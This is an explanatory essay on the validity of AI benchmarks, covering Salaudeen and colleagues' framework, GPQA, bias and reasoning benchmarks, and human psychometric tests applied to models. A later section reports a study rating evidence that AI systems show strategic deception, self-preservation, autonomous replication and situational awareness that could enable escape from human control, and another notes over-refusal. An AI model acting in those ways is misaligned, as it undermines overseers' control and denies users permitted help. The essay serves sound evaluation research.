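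A benchmark score can predict another result for reasons nobody understands, then stop predicting it when conditions change. For example, GPQA accuracy might predict how 50 models do on a chemistry department's qualifying exam only because their training data contain both old exam papers and discussions of similar GPQA questions. If the department then wrote a completely new exam, the prediction might fail even though the models and their GPQA scores had not changed. It might also fail if developers started training models on GPQA-style questions, because GPQA scores would rise without any improvement in chemistry. Nobody could foresee either failure from the original correlation alone, but someone who knew that the scores came from recall would expect both.

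Salaudeen and colleagues can answer that external validity covers such changes, and that they treat validation as a process that starts again when systems or uses change. This is a good answer where failures do little harm and are easy to notice. In a hospital, though, the first sign that a prediction has failed may be a harmed patient. Replication, which they require for high-stakes claims, doesn't help much if the second study repeats the conditions of the first.

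A causal account of the scores would give better protection, and Truong and Koyejo call for one in their textbook. But nobody can yet provide one for reasoning in language models, and people have to make decisions about AI in the meantime. Prediction without explanation therefore seems a sensible basis for low-stakes uses that somebody monitors closely, but it is a much weaker basis for the high-stakes decisions that most concern Salaudeen and colleagues.

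### Advice to policymakers

In September 2025, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a short version of the argument for policymakers. It reduces the framework to three questions: what exactly someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence there is that the claim is valid, given that test. One of its examples is Anthropic's description of Claude as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities".

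In the brief, Salaudeen and colleagues also recommend that policymakers require developers to justify their evaluations before deploying an AI system in a critical field such as healthcare. Developers would have to state which capability claims the evaluations are meant to support, and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims. This would cost little compared with new trials, and it would give critics specific statements to test. A developer could still make narrow claims in the official statement and much broader ones in its advertising, so a regulator would have to compare the two.

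The brief is less careful about GPQA's external validity than the research behind it. It credits GPQA with external validity "by demonstrating generalization to other external graduate-level assessments", so a legislator who read only the brief would think that someone had compared GPQA with other tests. Salaudeen and colleagues had written in "Measurement to Meaning" that nobody had compared GPQA accuracy with other multiple-choice science tests, and that its generalization was unverified.

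## Rival approaches, tests and outside uses

### Where evaluation should begin

Salaudeen and colleagues wrote for people who have a published score and need to know which claims it supports. People building a test can start earlier, by deciding what it should measure. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers usually rush this decision, and they adapt Adcock and Collier's work into four levels that make it explicit. The first is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word such as "demeaning". The second is the systematized concept, which is one explicit definition. The third is the measurement instruments, which apply that definition through annotation guidelines, classifiers or scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements, which are the values the instruments produce.

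Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers first choose the groups, then use linguistics and social psychology to list the patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They also decide how to combine the patterns, for instance by adding up every occurrence. They recruit annotators and collect a sample of the system's outputs only after these steps. Outputs sampled from ordinary use measure something different from outputs sampled under deliberate attack.

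Finally, the researchers check both the definition and the instruments for validity. People with disabilities who read the definition might object that its list omits calling them "inspirational". They probably couldn't raise that objection after inspecting a classifier.

When a test's designers don't define the concept they want to measure, other people have to supply a definition. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only loosely, and both relied on crowdworkers. One worker might count a true generalization about a group as a stereotype while another might not, and the final score doesn't show that they disagreed.

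Salaudeen and colleagues' approach has a practical advantage, because a claim about a criterion, such as an exam result, doesn't require an agreed definition of anything abstract. For claims about a construct, Salaudeen and colleagues want a definition too, so the two approaches differ less than they first appear to. The approaches also share researchers. Wang co-wrote both "Measurement to Meaning" and Wallach and colleagues' paper, and Wallach also worked on the evaluation-science paper.

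The main drawback of starting with the concept is how much work it takes. In *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this work by having OpenAI's o3 model define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. For each concept, they compared a definition from a single prompt, one from a team of AI agents that reviewed the literature and simulated an expert panel, and one they extracted from a published paper.

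Two experts, both co-authors, took one concept each and spent about 15 hours assessing its three definitions. All three definitions of hate-based rhetoric scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. One AI-written definition explained race and ethnicity, circularly, as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". For digital empathy, the single prompt scored 4 for clarity, the agents 1 and the published paper 2. (The published papers were not written for this format, so their low scores don't show that AI defines concepts better than people do.)

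Agarwal and colleagues also labeled the same texts using each definition and measured how well one set of labels predicted another, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). Scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for digital empathy, so even detailed definitions of the same concept can divide it up very differently. They did not test whether any of the definitions led to better measurements. For now, the effort seems easiest to justify for a contested concept that a company or regulator will measure for years, and hardest for a one-time choice between two chatbots.

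### Tests made for people

*Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that borrowing a test psychologists have already validated does not avoid this work. It compares using such a test on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died, because it has no pulse.

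Psychologists choose and score test items by studying how a particular population answers them. Before comparing people with AI models, researchers would need to establish measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait being measured have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Formally, F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*), where F is the distribution, *X* the answers, *ξ* the trait, *y* its level and *g* the group.

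A common way to check this is to model the answer to each item as *X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ, where *ξ* is the trait, *α*ᵢ is a baseline, *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the item reflects the trait and *ε*ᵢ is noise. Researchers estimate these values separately for people and for models. If the estimates differ significantly, either the test is flawed or the trait, if models have it at all, is different in the two groups.

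Similar average scores are much weaker evidence. Suppose a personality test asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how talkative and how quiet they are. To measure extraversion, the scorer reverses the second answer, so a 4 becomes a 2. A model that answers 4 to everything then averages 3. In one reference sample, human averages on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model would look like an ordinary person. Sühr and colleagues report that some chatbots repeat the same answer like this.

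Salaudeen is the third of that paper's five authors. Three months after it first appeared, he and 32 others published *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which seems to recommend the opposite. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10% of an AGI score, and evaluators test it with tasks adapted from human tests.

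GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. These are results for 2025 models, and much stronger ones have come out since.

Fixing the ten abilities in advance prevents a system from passing by excelling on a favorable subset of tests, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI. The paper also criticizes the definition for not stating whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

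François Chollet had argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that human tests have another problem, because developers can see what kinds of task they contain, work out a general solution and program it in. He recommended using psychometric methods to build new tests of how well AI acquires new skills, and the ARC benchmarks grew out of this proposal. Wallach and colleagues likewise want AI researchers to borrow social scientists' methods, and warn against simply reusing tests designed for people.

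The two papers Salaudeen co-authored are easier to reconcile if the claim about AGI is narrow. If AGI means being able to do what a well-educated adult can do, tasks from human tests are an obvious choice. GPT-5's 57% then describes roughly how much of a long list of tasks it could do. It doesn't show that GPT-5 had 57% of a person's intelligence, or that its zero for memory reflects the same trait that a low score reflects in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues encourage the stronger reading when they say they are investigating whether AI has the underlying abilities that humans have. That claim needs the evidence of invariance that Sühr and colleagues ask for.

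The total also depends on the weights. A system with no long-term memory and a system with middling results in everything could both score 57%, though they would be useful for very different things. Ordinary benchmarks have weights too, often unintended ones. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. Law therefore counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average.

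### Benchmarks that share a label

Whether different tests of "reasoning", or of "bias", measure the same thing is partly an empirical question. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), including Koyejo, Wang and Wallach, collected data on it in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and labelled each benchmark based mainly on what its designers said it measured.

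They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the middling ones, and four on which scores depended on the format of the answer. The instructions for bAbI, one of the latter four, called for a one-word reply, but 52 of its 1,000 sampled questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on those.

For the remaining 48, Desai and colleagues checked whether benchmarks rank the models in a similar order. Their measure, the Spearman correlation, is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. High correlations between benchmarks with the same label would indicate convergent validity, and lower ones between benchmarks with different labels would indicate discriminant validity. Psychologists normally compare a new test with one they have already validated. AI has few such tests, if any, so the researchers compared whole groups of benchmarks.

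The safety benchmarks often failed the convergent test. Correlations between benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal, bias or safety detection, varied widely and were frequently near or below zero. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability benchmarks than for safety benchmarks.

The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. With summarization excluded, benchmarks that shared a label correlated no more strongly, on average, than benchmarks with different labels. Models ranked much the same on knowledge tests as on reasoning tests. An analysis of individual questions based on the Rasch model supported this, since giving each model separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning predicted its answers hardly any better than giving it one ability for both.

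One pair of labels, refusal and over-refusal, did separate clearly. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it answers harmless requests that sound harmful. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. A developer who reported only refusal scores could therefore present a model as safe without revealing that it was overcautious.

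How benchmarks scored answers also affected whether their results agreed, sometimes more than their subject did. Benchmarks that used an AI judge tended to correlate with each other, and this shared method predicted similar rankings better than a shared label did. Results for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed much more closely than results for gender bias from two different benchmarks.

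In one question from BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score counts both as the same mistake. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A better BBQ score for a new model may therefore reflect better reasoning, with no change in bias. BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

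These correlations do not prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same thing in AI, because a generally stronger model will tend to do better on both kinds of test. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, though they suggest a statistical method for doing so.

Weak correlations are also ambiguous. The Apgar score for newborn babies combines five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and the total can be useful even if the signs don't correlate. A label such as "bias" might similarly cover several distinct problems. The main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after, but the sample includes many small models and lacks the strongest ones of late 2026.

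Andrew Bean and colleagues reached similar conclusions in *Measuring What Matters* (2025), for which 29 experts reviewed the papers behind 445 benchmarks. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

### Rating the evidence on loss of control

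Salaudeen and colleagues described their own ratings of GPQA as subjective, so other people might not agree on such ratings. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They used the framework to assess 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (copying itself without human help).

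Three of the authors rated each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They left out criterion validity because no accepted standard exists for properties like these, and consequential validity because they were judging the claims rather than the effects of using the tests. They called a study's evidence "speculative" if any rating was insufficient. If most ratings were cautionary, they called the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study found. If at least two were reasonable, they called it "highly" plausible or implausible.

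Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative, because one study supported it and one counted against it, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. No study received a reasonable rating for external validity. Uuk and colleagues summarize the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", but they have no model of how the eight properties would combine to cause it.

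The raters were unanimous on 60% of the 75 scores, and all three gave different ratings only once. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time, but they would have agreed about 64% of the time by chance, because 79% of all individual ratings were cautionary. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24. Gwet's AC1, which is designed for lopsided ratings, was 0.67. Even the higher figure is weak evidence that the raters could tell strong studies from weak ones, since they so rarely used the top and bottom ratings. They also had access to AI-generated lists of possible validity problems, so their judgments were not fully independent.

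Situational awareness was the only property whose verdict could have changed direction with stricter or more lenient rating. Three studies found evidence for it, and three, including the one with the best validity ratings, found evidence against it. The verdict could have ranged from "weakly plausible" with more lenient raters to "highly implausible" with stricter ones.

The rules allow stricter standards to produce a more confident conclusion. The best-rated study could support "highly implausible" on its own if no usable study pointed the other way, and that could happen if raters dismissed the positive studies as insufficient. Uuk and colleagues tested different levels of strictness but not different rules for combining the ratings, so other verdicts may also depend on their method.

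The verdicts cover models available up to mid-2025, and models have advanced a great deal since. "Weakly implausible" is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a current model can recognize a safety test.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, and the risk may still be large. If a model deceives its users in an artificial experiment, the result is weak evidence that it would do so in an office and no evidence that it wouldn't. Evidence of safety would have to come from realistic tests in which the model had a good opportunity to misbehave and didn't. Even a model that behaved well in all 300 independent trials could still misbehave in up to about 1% of similar cases, at 95% confidence. If it handled a million such cases a day, it could fail in up to about 10,000 of them.

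Some of the missing evidence may never exist. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model can copy itself across the real internet, so a regulator who waited for studies with high external validity might wait until the harm had happened. Uuk and colleagues instead recommend more realistic tests, monitoring after release and independent evaluators. They also acknowledge that their selection of studies is biased toward striking demonstrations of bad behavior, because they chose studies partly for their influence and such demonstrations attract more attention than null results.

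### Reception

Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a Stanford workshop where Salaudeen, Koyejo and Wang took the argument to a wider group from universities, companies, nonprofits and policy organizations. In one exercise, participants moved around the room to show how far they agreed with deliberately provocative statements about AI. They ended up scattered across the room, with almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means in an AI system or whether such systems have it.

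The workshop also discussed what psychologists call jingle and jangle fallacies. A jingle fallacy treats two different things as the same because they share a name, and a jangle fallacy treats one thing as two because it has two names. Desai and colleagues' results may contain both, since "bias" may refer to different things, and "knowledge" and "reasoning" may refer to the same thing. Some of the organizers have begun an AI Construct Lexis, a shared reference work on AI traits, modeled on the Cognitive Atlas in psychology. It could become a first step towards the nomological network that "Measurement to Meaning" lacks, though even with agreed definitions, researchers would still need to find out how the traits relate.

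Much of the follow-up research shares co-authors with the two 2025 papers, including the studies by Desai, Sühr and Agarwal and their colleagues. The study by Uuk and colleagues does not, which makes it a more independent trial of the framework. It is also the one most directly aimed at regulators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues address their advice to the EU's AI Office and national safety institutes. Their advice is a proposal, not evidence that regulators require developers to justify their evaluations in the framework's terms.

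Salaudeen and colleagues explain how to examine the evidence for a claim, but not how to combine ratings from studies that disagree. Uuk and colleagues had to invent rules for this, and they acknowledge that nobody can validate those rules without an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is.
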